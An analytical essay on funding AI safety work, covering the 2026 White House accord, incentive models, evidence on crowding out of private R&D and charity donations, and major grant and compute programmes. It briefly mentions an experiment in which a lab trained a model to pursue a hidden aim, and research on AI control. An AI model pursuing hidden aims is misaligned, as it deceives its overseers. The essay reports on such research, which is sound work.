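The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories accept something close to the polluter-pays principle. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes their statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

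The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and has controls to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

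The companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the wording of each layer, and the layer on outside audits doesn't specify who pays. Presumably the company does, since it must "partner with" the auditor. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord doesn't define independence or require companies to publish audit results. It also contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance.

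The accord's language is weak too. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise. But the accord also includes the firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this".

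That commitment might still have legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a lab that breaks a public promise. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that negligent companies would face punishment under existing security laws anyway. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after harm has occurred, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

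Seven companies made a similar voluntary agreement with President Biden in July 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *How's AI self-regulation going?* (2024) found that they had made progress on testing their models for weaknesses and invested in safety research. But the companies could change their policies at any time without real consequences, and it is hard to know how much they would have done without the agreement.

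The new accord may add little to the labs' costs. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that all the signatories already have the four layers in place. AI Central suspects that they want Congress to turn the accord into law because smaller competitors would then have to build the same systems from scratch. A $10 million compliance cost would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Any rule with a large fixed cost has this problem, which is a reason to exempt small companies, as California and New York do from their heavier requirements.

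### Punishing unsafe labs or rewarding safe ones

Penalties are not always better than rewards. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race between developers for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer advances one step and pays for precautions, while an unsafe developer advances s steps (s > 1) and spends nothing on them. If a developer never takes precautions, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability p.

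When the prize is large enough, developers as a group do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But developers imitate whoever is most successful, and this favours safe conduct only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If s is 1.5, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between those thresholds, all the developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe conduct tends to take over.

Han and colleagues consider two ways out. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities. Or it can reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, the developer also slows itself down. If a reward adds r steps to the rival's speed and costs the giver k steps, rewarding has the advantage over unsafe conduct when

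p > 1 − (1 + r − k)/(3s).

If r is 3 and k is 1.5, the threshold drops from 78 to 44 per cent. Two developers that reward each other then advance 2.5 steps per round, faster than an unsafe developer's 1.5. Rewards can therefore make development safer and faster, but only when r is greater than k. Rewards are also hard to sustain, because a safe developer does best by accepting them without giving any.

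Between the two thresholds, punishment usually reduces unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards. Rewards work better when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more. When p is below the lower threshold, very effective punishment does harm by holding back fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be better when the risk is clearly high.

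The model probably makes punishment look worse than it is, because in it a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also hurt the public, society would want precautions at much lower values of p. In the model, rivals give the rewards and punishments, not governments or donors. If an outsider paid for the reward, k would be zero. A reward that adds one step would then lower the threshold from 78 to 56 per cent, but it wouldn't lower the threshold at all if it also set the giver back one step.

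### Subsidy with conditions

Donors and governments can reward safe conduct by attaching conditions to a subsidy. A donor might, for example, match every dollar a lab spends on safety. This halves the price of safety work for the lab, which encourages it to buy more. But donors usually limit how much they will match. If a lab already spends $300 million on safety and a donor matches up to $50 million, the lab can collect the $50 million without spending any more on safety, and its next dollar of safety work still costs it a full dollar.

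Something similar happened with American roads, where the federal government requires states to pay part of the cost of the highway projects it supports. States often spent more than the required share anyway, and the economist Brian Knight found in 2002 that federal grants largely replaced state spending. A donor could avoid this by matching only what a lab spends above its usual amount, though the lab might then delay safety work until the offer began.

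A donor can also require the lab to maintain its own spending. American school aid has had rules like this for decades. Under Title I, the federal government gives extra money to schools with many poor children, and school districts must use it to "supplement, not supplant" state and local money. Districts must also generally keep state and local spending at 90 per cent or more of the previous level. Even so, the economist Nora Gordon found in 2004 that the grants initially raised school spending by their full amount, but within about three years local governments had offset much of the increase by contributing less.

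Such a rule would be even easier to get around in a fast-growing industry. Suppose a lab spent $100 million on safety this year and plans to spend $200 million next year. A donor offers $80 million on condition that the lab's own safety spending doesn't fall below $100 million. The lab accepts and spends $120 million of its own money. Total spending is the $200 million the lab had already planned, so the donor has added nothing. Requiring the lab to maintain the share of its computing power that goes to safety would work better, but the donor would need access to the lab's internal records and a precise definition of safety work.

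Such a condition can also bind the funder. The FDA may collect fees from drug companies only if the government's own spending on drug review stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. This stops Congress from replacing all the public money with fees.

Governments could also offer labs subsidized compute in exchange for safety commitments, such as outside testing before release. But a lab could do the promised safety work on the subsidized machines and move its own machines from safety to building more powerful models. It would also have less reason to keep its promises once it had the compute, so a government would do better to provide access in stages and stop if the lab broke the agreement.

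Such promises can be hard to enforce even inside a company. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning highly capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received that much.

The US government briefly tried a similar exchange using land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease sites for AI data centres to companies that accepted conditions, including security requirements and evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before it was clear whether companies would comply.

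A lab can turn down a subsidy if meeting the conditions would cost more than the subsidy provides. A $20 million grant won't persuade a lab to accept a delay that costs it $500 million. The labs most likely to accept are those that already meet the conditions or nearly do, so the money may go to the most careful labs and leave the most reckless ones unaffected.

A donor may get more influence by supporting a lab early, when it needs the money. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led the donor, now called Coefficient Giving. He left the board in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

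## Does public research money displace private money in other fields?

Nobody has directly measured how much labs cut their own safety spending when outsiders pay for safety work. Economists have estimated the same fraction, c, in other fields for decades, mostly by comparing government spending on companies' research and development (R&D) with the companies' own R&D spending.

Comparisons between companies can easily mislead, because companies that do a lot of research tend to win more public money. Public and private spending may therefore rise together even if each grant only replaces money the company would have spent itself. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) gives an example in its review of 35 years of research on this question. In 1984, Frank Lichtenberg found that companies with more government research contracts mostly spent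 more on their own research. But when he looked at how the same companies changed over time, increases in government money went with decreases in their own research spending.

### Thirty-three results

David and colleagues assembled 33 results, and in a third of them public money replaced private money. This happened in 9 of the 19 results for companies or parts of companies, but in only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries. The industry and country results probably make subsidy look better than it is, because a breakthrough such as gene-splicing attracts both governments and companies to the same industry. Public money can also push up researchers' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. The company-level results are therefore a better guide to c, though David and colleagues doubted that one answer could fit such different programmes.

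Economists since 2000 have mostly found less crowding out. Dimos and Pugh combined 52 company-level studies in 2016 and found neither crowding out on average nor substantial extra private spending, which would put c near zero.

According to David and colleagues, the Norwegian government paid half the cost of approved projects at technology companies, and the companies paid the other half from their existing research budgets. The companies' own research spending therefore didn't change at first, but it ended up permanently higher in the longer run.

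AI labs differ from the typical company in these studies. They are rich and few, and they compete for the same scarce staff. They can also use much of what outsiders fund without receiving a grant.

### Companies with and without cash

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme has produced very different results. It gives grants through 11 federal agencies, and Cohen (2026) puts the current limits at $305,000 for a first-phase award and $2 million for a second-phase award.

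*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) compared companies that won these grants in the early 1990s with companies that applied unsuccessfully or never applied. To separate cause from effect, Wallsten used differences in how much grant money was available to each company. He found that grants displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar, which means c was about 1. But he could estimate this for only 81 of his 481 companies, because he lacked research budgets for the rest, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

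Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied energy companies that applied for grants from one US Department of Energy programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Using data from 1995 to 2013, Howell found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent. Early-stage grants also increased patents and revenue. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that the larger second-phase grants had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, and that stronger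 companies tended not to apply for them.

Wallsten measured companies' own research spending, while Howell measured venture capital. They also studied different kinds of company, and an example shows why that matters. Two companies each have three possible projects, which cost $1 million apiece and would return 30, 20 and 5 per cent. Both companies are willing to invest in any project that returns more than 10 per cent. The rich company does the first two projects, but the poor one has only $1 million and can't borrow, so it does only the first.

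If the government pays for the project that returns 20 per cent, the poor company does twice as much research. The rich company does the same research as before and has $1 million to spare. It would do more research only if the grant were for the project that returns 5 per cent.

The evidence fits this explanation. The effects Howell found were larger for companies short of money. Santoleri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a European programme modelled on the American one. Some applicants received an official mark of quality but no money, and their performance didn't improve, so the cash itself apparently helped. Listed companies like those in Wallsten's sample can usually raise money from investors. However, Josh Lerner's *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1996) found that winners of the American grants grew faster than similar companies over ten years, so the programme may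 have helped companies even where it displaced some of their spending.

How a programme chooses projects also matters. According to a Cato Institute article, government money is often cheaper than other capital, so companies may ask for it first, even for projects they could finance privately. Officials then have to pick out the proposals that would benefit society but wouldn't attract private money. But Howell, Rathje and colleagues found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* that US Air Force grants led to more adoption of new technology when companies could propose their own projects than when the Air Force specified what it wanted.

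A leading AI lab is much more like the rich company than the poor one. If a donor gave cash for safety work that the lab already considered worthwhile, c would probably be close to 1. Howell's result is more relevant to new non-profits and start-ups that build safety tools, because many of them can't begin without a grant. Funding them can create work that would not otherwise exist, though a lab may still do less safety work of its own once it can use their tools.

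### Defence research at larger companies

Rich companies don't always use public research money to replace their own spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and about 12,500 French companies, large and small, from 1980 to 2015. They relied on changes in defence budgets caused by wars and changes of government, which have little to do with companies' research plans. These budget changes affect some industries far more than others. When the United States increased military research after the attacks of September 2001, for example, the aerospace industry was much more exposed than the textile industry.

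In the international data, a 10 per cent increase in public money for an industry's research raised its companies' own R&D by about 5 per cent the following year. For individual French companies the increase was about 1.2 per cent, or €0.85 of extra private money for each public euro, which would make c about −0.85. The French estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about €1.80. It is good evidence against heavy crowding out, but weaker evidence that public money leads companies to spend more.

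The large fixed costs of research may be one reason for the increase. Once a government contract has paid for a laboratory, or for scientists to learn a new technique, a company's other projects become cheaper. A safety subsidy could work the same way if a donor paid for a secure test environment inside an AI lab and the lab then ran more tests in it. But this would only happen if the lab wanted to do more safety work once the fixed cost was covered.

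Moretti and colleagues also roughly compared grants with tax credits, which lower the price of research. They estimated that the US federal tax credit cost $11.3 billion and raised total R&D by $14.2 billion, while direct grants of the same value would have raised it by $30.7 billion. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Still, the estimates are a reason to doubt that price subsidies always do better than direct funding, as they did in the example based on Tsoy's model.

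### Results that companies can use free of charge

Moretti and colleagues found that public research money for non-business organisations, such as universities, did not significantly raise or lower companies' own R&D. This is mildly reassuring for donors who pay for safety research outside AI labs, though the result is an average over many industries and kinds of research.

Public research can even lead companies to spend more. David and colleagues describe a study by their co-author Andrew Toole of seven areas of medicine over 15 years. When the stock of publicly funded basic research was 10 per cent larger, drug companies' own R&D was about 5 per cent larger six to eight years later. This result may not apply to AI safety, because basic medical research gives drug companies new products to develop, while a published method for preventing a rare AI catastrophe may give a lab nothing to sell.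 A lag of six to eight years is also long compared with the pace of AI development.

In *Heart of Darkness*, a theoretical paper on how public and private research interact, David and Hall (2000) note that companies may also put less into long-term projects if they expect to use public results later. Or they may do more research of their own so that they can understand and apply those results. An AI lab might do both, leaving alignment theory to academics while hiring more people to adapt the academics' methods to its unreleased models.

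The semiconductor industry is a closer parallel to a handful of labs that share tools. According to David and colleagues, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that American chip companies spent less on R&D when they joined a government-supported research consortium. Irwin and Klenow suggested that the companies no longer had to duplicate one another's work.

A drop in private spending is not necessarily a loss to safety. If five labs would each have spent $10 million to build the same testing tool, and a foundation builds one for $10 million that all of them can use, the labs save $50 million. The usual formula gives c = 5, meaning that private spending falls by $5 for each dollar of subsidy, but every lab still has the tool. The effect on safety depends on whether the labs spend the $50 million on other safety work or on more capable models.

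Even if public money crowds out private money, companies may not step in when the subsidy ends. In another study that David and colleagues review, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies about energy projects. An extra dollar of government money led the companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years. When the government cut a dollar, the companies cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and another 19 cents in the third. If labs reacted the same way, donors who withdrew in the hope that labs would take over might find that labs did less. However, the energy companies had lost funding for their own projects, while a lab that lost a free outside tool might have to replace it.

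### When researchers are scarce

Even if a subsidy displaces no private dollars (c = 0), it may buy little extra research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, observed that most R&D spending goes on salaries and that the supply of researchers responds only slowly to pay. When the government spends more, part of the money therefore raises existing researchers' pay instead of funding more research.

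Goolsbee tested this with American survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. As David and Hall interpret his estimates, a 10 per cent increase in federal R&D spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay by about 2.2 per cent in the short run and about 1 per cent after several years. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence, gained the most. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

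Companies without a subsidy have to match the higher salaries. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on Goolsbee's work, quotes his example of computer manufacturers, which received no federal money but had to pay electrical engineers more because other employers did.

David and Hall turn the argument into a model with a fixed number of researchers, in which a larger public budget always leaves fewer of them at private companies. Suppose only 100 people can do a certain kind of safety research. Labs spend $40 million a year on their salaries and donors spend $10 million, so each researcher earns $500,000. Labs employ 80 and donors pay for the other 20. The table shows what can happen if donors double their spending to $20 million.

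| Case | Salary | Researchers at labs | Researchers paid by donors | Labs' salary bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $500,000 | 80 | 20 | $40 million |
| Labs keep the same budget | $600,000 | 67 | 33 | $40 million |
| Labs keep the same staff | $1 million | 80 | 20 | $80 million |
| Labs keep the same budget and 10 new researchers join | $545,000 | 73 | 37 | $40 million |

If labs keep the same budget, c is zero in dollars. But the 13 researchers donors gain all come from labs, and the donors' extra $10 million only raises the pay of each of the 100 researchers by $100,000. If labs keep all 80 of their researchers instead, they have to spend twice as much. An economist who looked only at budgets would then conclude that the donors had persuaded labs to spend an extra $40 million on safety, even though nobody had done any more research.

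If higher pay attracts 10 new researchers, about $5.5 million of the extra money pays them and the remaining $4.5 million goes to raises for the original 100. The amount of research the subsidy buys therefore depends on how many people join and how soon. Goolsbee accepts that subsidies may encourage more people to become scientists, but training takes years.

Subsidies may raise pay less in an industry that can recruit from elsewhere. In simple comparisons of French companies and industries, Moretti and colleagues found that public money was associated with a much larger increase in the number of research staff than in their pay. Their causal estimates were mostly too imprecise to confirm this. Employees may gain even where workers are not especially scarce. Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, found that grants to small companies raised the pay of existing staff, particularly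 the longest-serving, though the companies also hired more people.

Goolsbee's argument probably applies strongly to experienced safety researchers, since there are few of them and both labs and non-profits want to hire them. It applies less to AI researchers in general, because safety donors fund only a small fraction of them and can hardly affect what most of them earn. Federal money, by contrast, made up about 36 to 60 per cent of American R&D spending in the period he studied. Labs can also move their own staff to safety, as Anthropic has done, so the supply of safety researchers isn't fixed.

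Hiring people away from labs isn't always a waste either. The example assumes all 100 researchers already work on safety. If half of the 13 who left the labs had been making models more capable, the donors would have added six or seven safety researchers and slightly slowed the development they were worried about. But the hiring would be more wasteful than the example suggests if labs replaced their lost safety researchers by hiring from universities, and donors then had to pay more to keep academic projects going.

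### Charities that raise less money

Non-profits that work on AI safety can lose other donations when they receive a grant. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. A government grant of $1,000 reduced private donations by $727 on average.

Andreoni and Payne found that private donations fall after a charity receives a government grant mainly because the charity does less fundraising. The traditional explanation is that donors give less because they have already paid through their taxes. After a $1,000 grant, a charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost it $772 in donations. Donors otherwise gave $45 more, so donations fell by $727 overall. Counting the money it saved on fundraising, the charity still came out $410 ahead. These figures come from the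 estimate Andreoni and Payne prefer. When they changed which charities they included, reduced fundraising explained at least 70 per cent of the lost donations.

Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used records from more than 13,000 Canadian charities and found that individuals would have given more after a government grant if the charities had kept up their fundraising. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary of this research, suggests that donors may take a grant as a sign of quality. An earlier version of Andreoni and Payne's paper, *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, attributed part of the lost income to smaller gifts from other charities. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's funding comes from foundations. If one large foundation supports an organisation, others may decide that it no longer needs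 their money.

The American and Canadian results apply fairly directly to non-profits that test models or write safety tools. A $1 million grant may add much less than $1 million to the organisation's budget if its director then stops looking for other donors. Andreoni and Payne estimate that charities would have lost no donations if they had kept up their fundraising, so a funder could make continued fundraising a condition of the grant.

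The comparison with labs is looser because they fund their safety teams from sales and investment. But a safety team still has to ask executives for staff and computing power. If a free outside tool leads it to ask for less, its budget may shrink even though the executives care about safety as much as before. Nobody has tested whether this happens. Funders would also find it harder to prevent at a lab than at a charity, which can show them its fundraising accounts, because outsiders rarely see what a safety team asked for and didn't get.

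## Would labs have done the work that grants and free compute pay for?

Nobody can measure c for AI safety directly, but outsiders can check whether a lab was already doing the work that grants pay for, or seemed likely to start. The answer varies a lot by topic and can change within a year or two.

### The largest programmes

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to work on the theory of alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, part of which Resolution will pass on to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution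 hopes to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, so the full grant is $2 million to $4 million per planned employee.

Together, the two main British programmes are smaller, at £86 million (about $115 million). The UK AI Security Institute launched one of them, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that it began with £15 million, along with up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Universities, non-profits and companies could apply, and shortlisted applicants worked with an assigned sponsor for four weeks to improve their proposals. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average is about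 £450,000 per project, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

The other British programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research. It pays for research into ways to prove mathematically that a system is safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes three ingredients: a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most of the researchers on its theory projects work at universities.

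In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, opened a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. The maximum award is $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the type of project, according to the University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World*. At those sizes, the fund would cover between ten and a few dozen projects.

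| Programme | Sum | Who pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Coefficient Giving | One non-profit |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | British government | Mostly universities |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Governments, foundations and companies | 60 projects |
| Multi-agent fund | Up to $10 million | Google, two foundations and ARIA | Academic and independent researchers |
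| Nvidia's pledge | $250 million of compute over five years | Nvidia | British researchers |

Other governments have spent less on research aimed at advanced AI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems from 2023, with $5 million of that coming from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In 2024, Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its safety institute. The European Union mostly pays for such work through general research programmes, though in 2025 its AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing the risks of advanced models.

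Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build a new organisation around it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

### What labs spend themselves

The best figure for any lab covers only Anthropic's compute over one week. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that from 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out was about 12 per cent.

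Anthropic's IPO filing makes it possible to estimate the 6 per cent in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million, or roughly $710 million a year.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The sample week falls just after the period the spending covers and may not have been typical. Some internal use of Claude, Anthropic's model, is unrelated to research, which makes the base too large. But Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The estimate also leaves out salaries, and Business Today's *Anthropic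 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't tell investors how much the company spends on safety research, but warned that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Zvi thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, based on his close reading of the filing it later made public, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If he is right, the filing would be a poor guide to Anthropic's plans, because a company selling shares has a reason to make its safety costs look modest.

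There is even less evidence for other labs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staff numbers and suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs an employer $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total is $300 million a year. But job titles are a weak basis for this estimate, because an engineer who builds monitoring software may not count as safety staff, and someone on a "trust and safety" team may spend the day removing spam.

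*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling steadily at Anthropic. That is surprising given Anthropic's reputation, and the count may reflect the company's blog more than its research. A lab that goes from 10 safety posts out of 20 to 15 out of 60 has increased its safety output by half, but the safety share has dropped from 50 to 25 per cent. The count also gives a short note the same weight as a year's work, and it can't compare the labs fairly, because a paper in an index isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

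These estimates are weak, but they suggest that outside money is no longer small compared with what labs spend. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments of over $1 billion for 2026 exceed the rough annual figure for Anthropic's safety compute, although many of those commitments cover several years and some pay for policy work. Donors now provide enough that a lab could cut its safety budget in response, which was hardly possible a few years ago, when they provided so little.

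### Topics that labs leave alone

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for safety topics that labs neglect. It sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. Many were about improving human feedback or working out what happens inside a model. None was about multi-agent safety or AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm.

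Labs may do work that they don't publish, so the institute also considered which research they had an incentive to do. It expected slow progress without outside help in three areas: multi-agent safety, designing systems to be safe from the start, and model organisms (deliberately faulty models, which Guest and colleagues also want researchers to study). One worry about model organisms was that a lab might not want to produce evidence that would encourage regulation.

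Two of those three predictions now look wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and then asked teams of researchers to identify that aim. Google DeepMind has started working on multi-agent safety. Labs still seem to leave safety by design mostly to others, however.

It is hard to know why labs entered the other two, and a count of papers would not settle it. They might have done so anyway once their models became more capable, in which case early grants started the work a year or two sooner. Or they might have entered because outsiders had shown that the topic was worth studying, in which case the grants increased labs' own spending and c was negative.

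### Three cases

One of ARIA's grants went to Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham for work on "supermartingale certificates". Such a certificate is a function V that gives each state of a system a number, never below zero, which on average does not rise from one step to the next. If V is at least 1 in every dangerous state, the probability that a system starting in state x₀ ever reaches one is at most

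V(x₀).

A robot that starts where V is 0.01 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever getting into danger. Giacobbe's project extends the method to requirements about the order of events, for example that the robot always returns to its base after an alarm.

Labs have little commercial reason to pay for this. Nobody can write a mathematical model of everything a chatbot might encounter, or a complete list of the states that count as dangerous, so the method can't yet certify the products labs sell. Google DeepMind published methods for proving things about small neural networks in the late 2010s, but no leading lab has a known programme on the scale of ARIA's, so c is probably close to zero here.

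However, labs may also be unable to use work they don't want, which counts against treating the grant as a subsidy to them. ARIA now says it wants fleets of AI agents to verify critical computer systems and the machinery those systems control. If that succeeds, power grids and hospitals may benefit most. The grant could be an excellent use of £59 million without reducing any lab's safety costs.

The multi-agent fund supports research closer to what labs already do, and Google DeepMind was clearly interested in the subject before the fund existed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) mentions the company's 2025 framework for understanding interactions between agents and its later study of traps that attackers can set for them. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists three papers that inspired the call for proposals, and the first is by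 Google DeepMind.

But the fund covers more than one kind of problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* distinguishes teams of agents that work for a single organisation from agents that belong to different organisations and meet on shared systems. Labs have a strong interest in the first kind. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and it checks each action before the agent carries it out. A grant to study how one company should supervise its own agents would probably pay for research Anthropic needs anyway.

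It is less obvious who would pay to study a market in which one company's purchasing agent bargains with thousands of others. No lab controls such a market or bears most of the harm if it fails. Realistic test environments, another of the fund's priorities, would also help every developer. The usual public goods argument applies here, so c should be lower even though Google DeepMind is interested in the field.

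Resolution is also a mixture. Part of its founding team comes from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to how neural networks change during training. Few people inside labs sponsor that sort of theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company concentrates on work that needs its best models and a lot of compute, and wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not suit any one lab's plans. OpenAI would naturally prefer that others pay for the conceptual and theoretical work, but its account fits what labs publish.

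Resolution also plans to automate much of its research, and this plan overlaps much more with labs' work. Anthropic already uses AI agents to do alignment research. Resolution says its own work will be more rigorous, because a proof is a firmer test of an automated researcher's success than a rising score.

Much of Resolution's founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without the $160 million grant, they would presumably have kept doing alignment research for the government, or perhaps for a lab. Their new salaries add to safety spending, but the grant's first effect was partly to move scarce researchers from one safety employer to another.

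That team had run the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, but it expects to offer other academic grants. The departures may be unrelated to this change. If they contributed to it, a donor displaced a government's work, an effect that the usual comparison between donors and labs would not include.

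A funder's speed also affects whether it pays for work that labs would have done anyway. Applications to the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, and the government announced the awards almost seven months later. That is a long time by the standard of the critics who advise funders to avoid anything a lab would produce within a couple of months, since a lab can move a team onto a new topic in a week. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, took six weeks to agree its grant to Resolution. A slow funder can still get good value from theory that labs ignore, but it is badly placed to compete with them on urgent practical problems.

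### Free compute

Safety researchers can get free compute from several sources besides Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project. Britain has a public supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI, and the United States has run a pilot scheme since 2024 that gives academics access to public machines and donated credits. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

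The largest promise comes from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. In October 2026 it pledged compute "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the compute is for the wider research community, and some is for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Nvidia will pay for access through its British cloud partners, but it had not yet chosen them or agreed the commercial terms when it announced the pledge.

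The stated value of a compute donation is usually a poor guide to what it cost the giver. Suppose a cloud company donates $50 million of compute at its list price of $4 per chip-hour, or 12.5 million hours. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, and electricity and upkeep cost $1 an hour, the gift costs the company $12.5 million. If the company has to turn away a customer who would have paid a discounted $3 an hour, the gift costs it $37.5 million. Any credits that researchers don't use cost the company nothing.

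Credits for using a lab's own models can cost the lab even less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic had about 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. On that basis, $100,000 of free access would cost the company about $15,000 if it had spare machines. Anthropic says it has none because customers want more than it can supply, so free access may cost it nearly the full $100,000 in lost sales.

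Nvidia's case is different because it will be paying other companies. Its real cost will depend on the discount it negotiates, and some of the money may return when those companies buy more Nvidia chips. The research will also include work with Nvidia's software for running agents securely. Researchers who learn the software may keep using it, which would benefit Nvidia.

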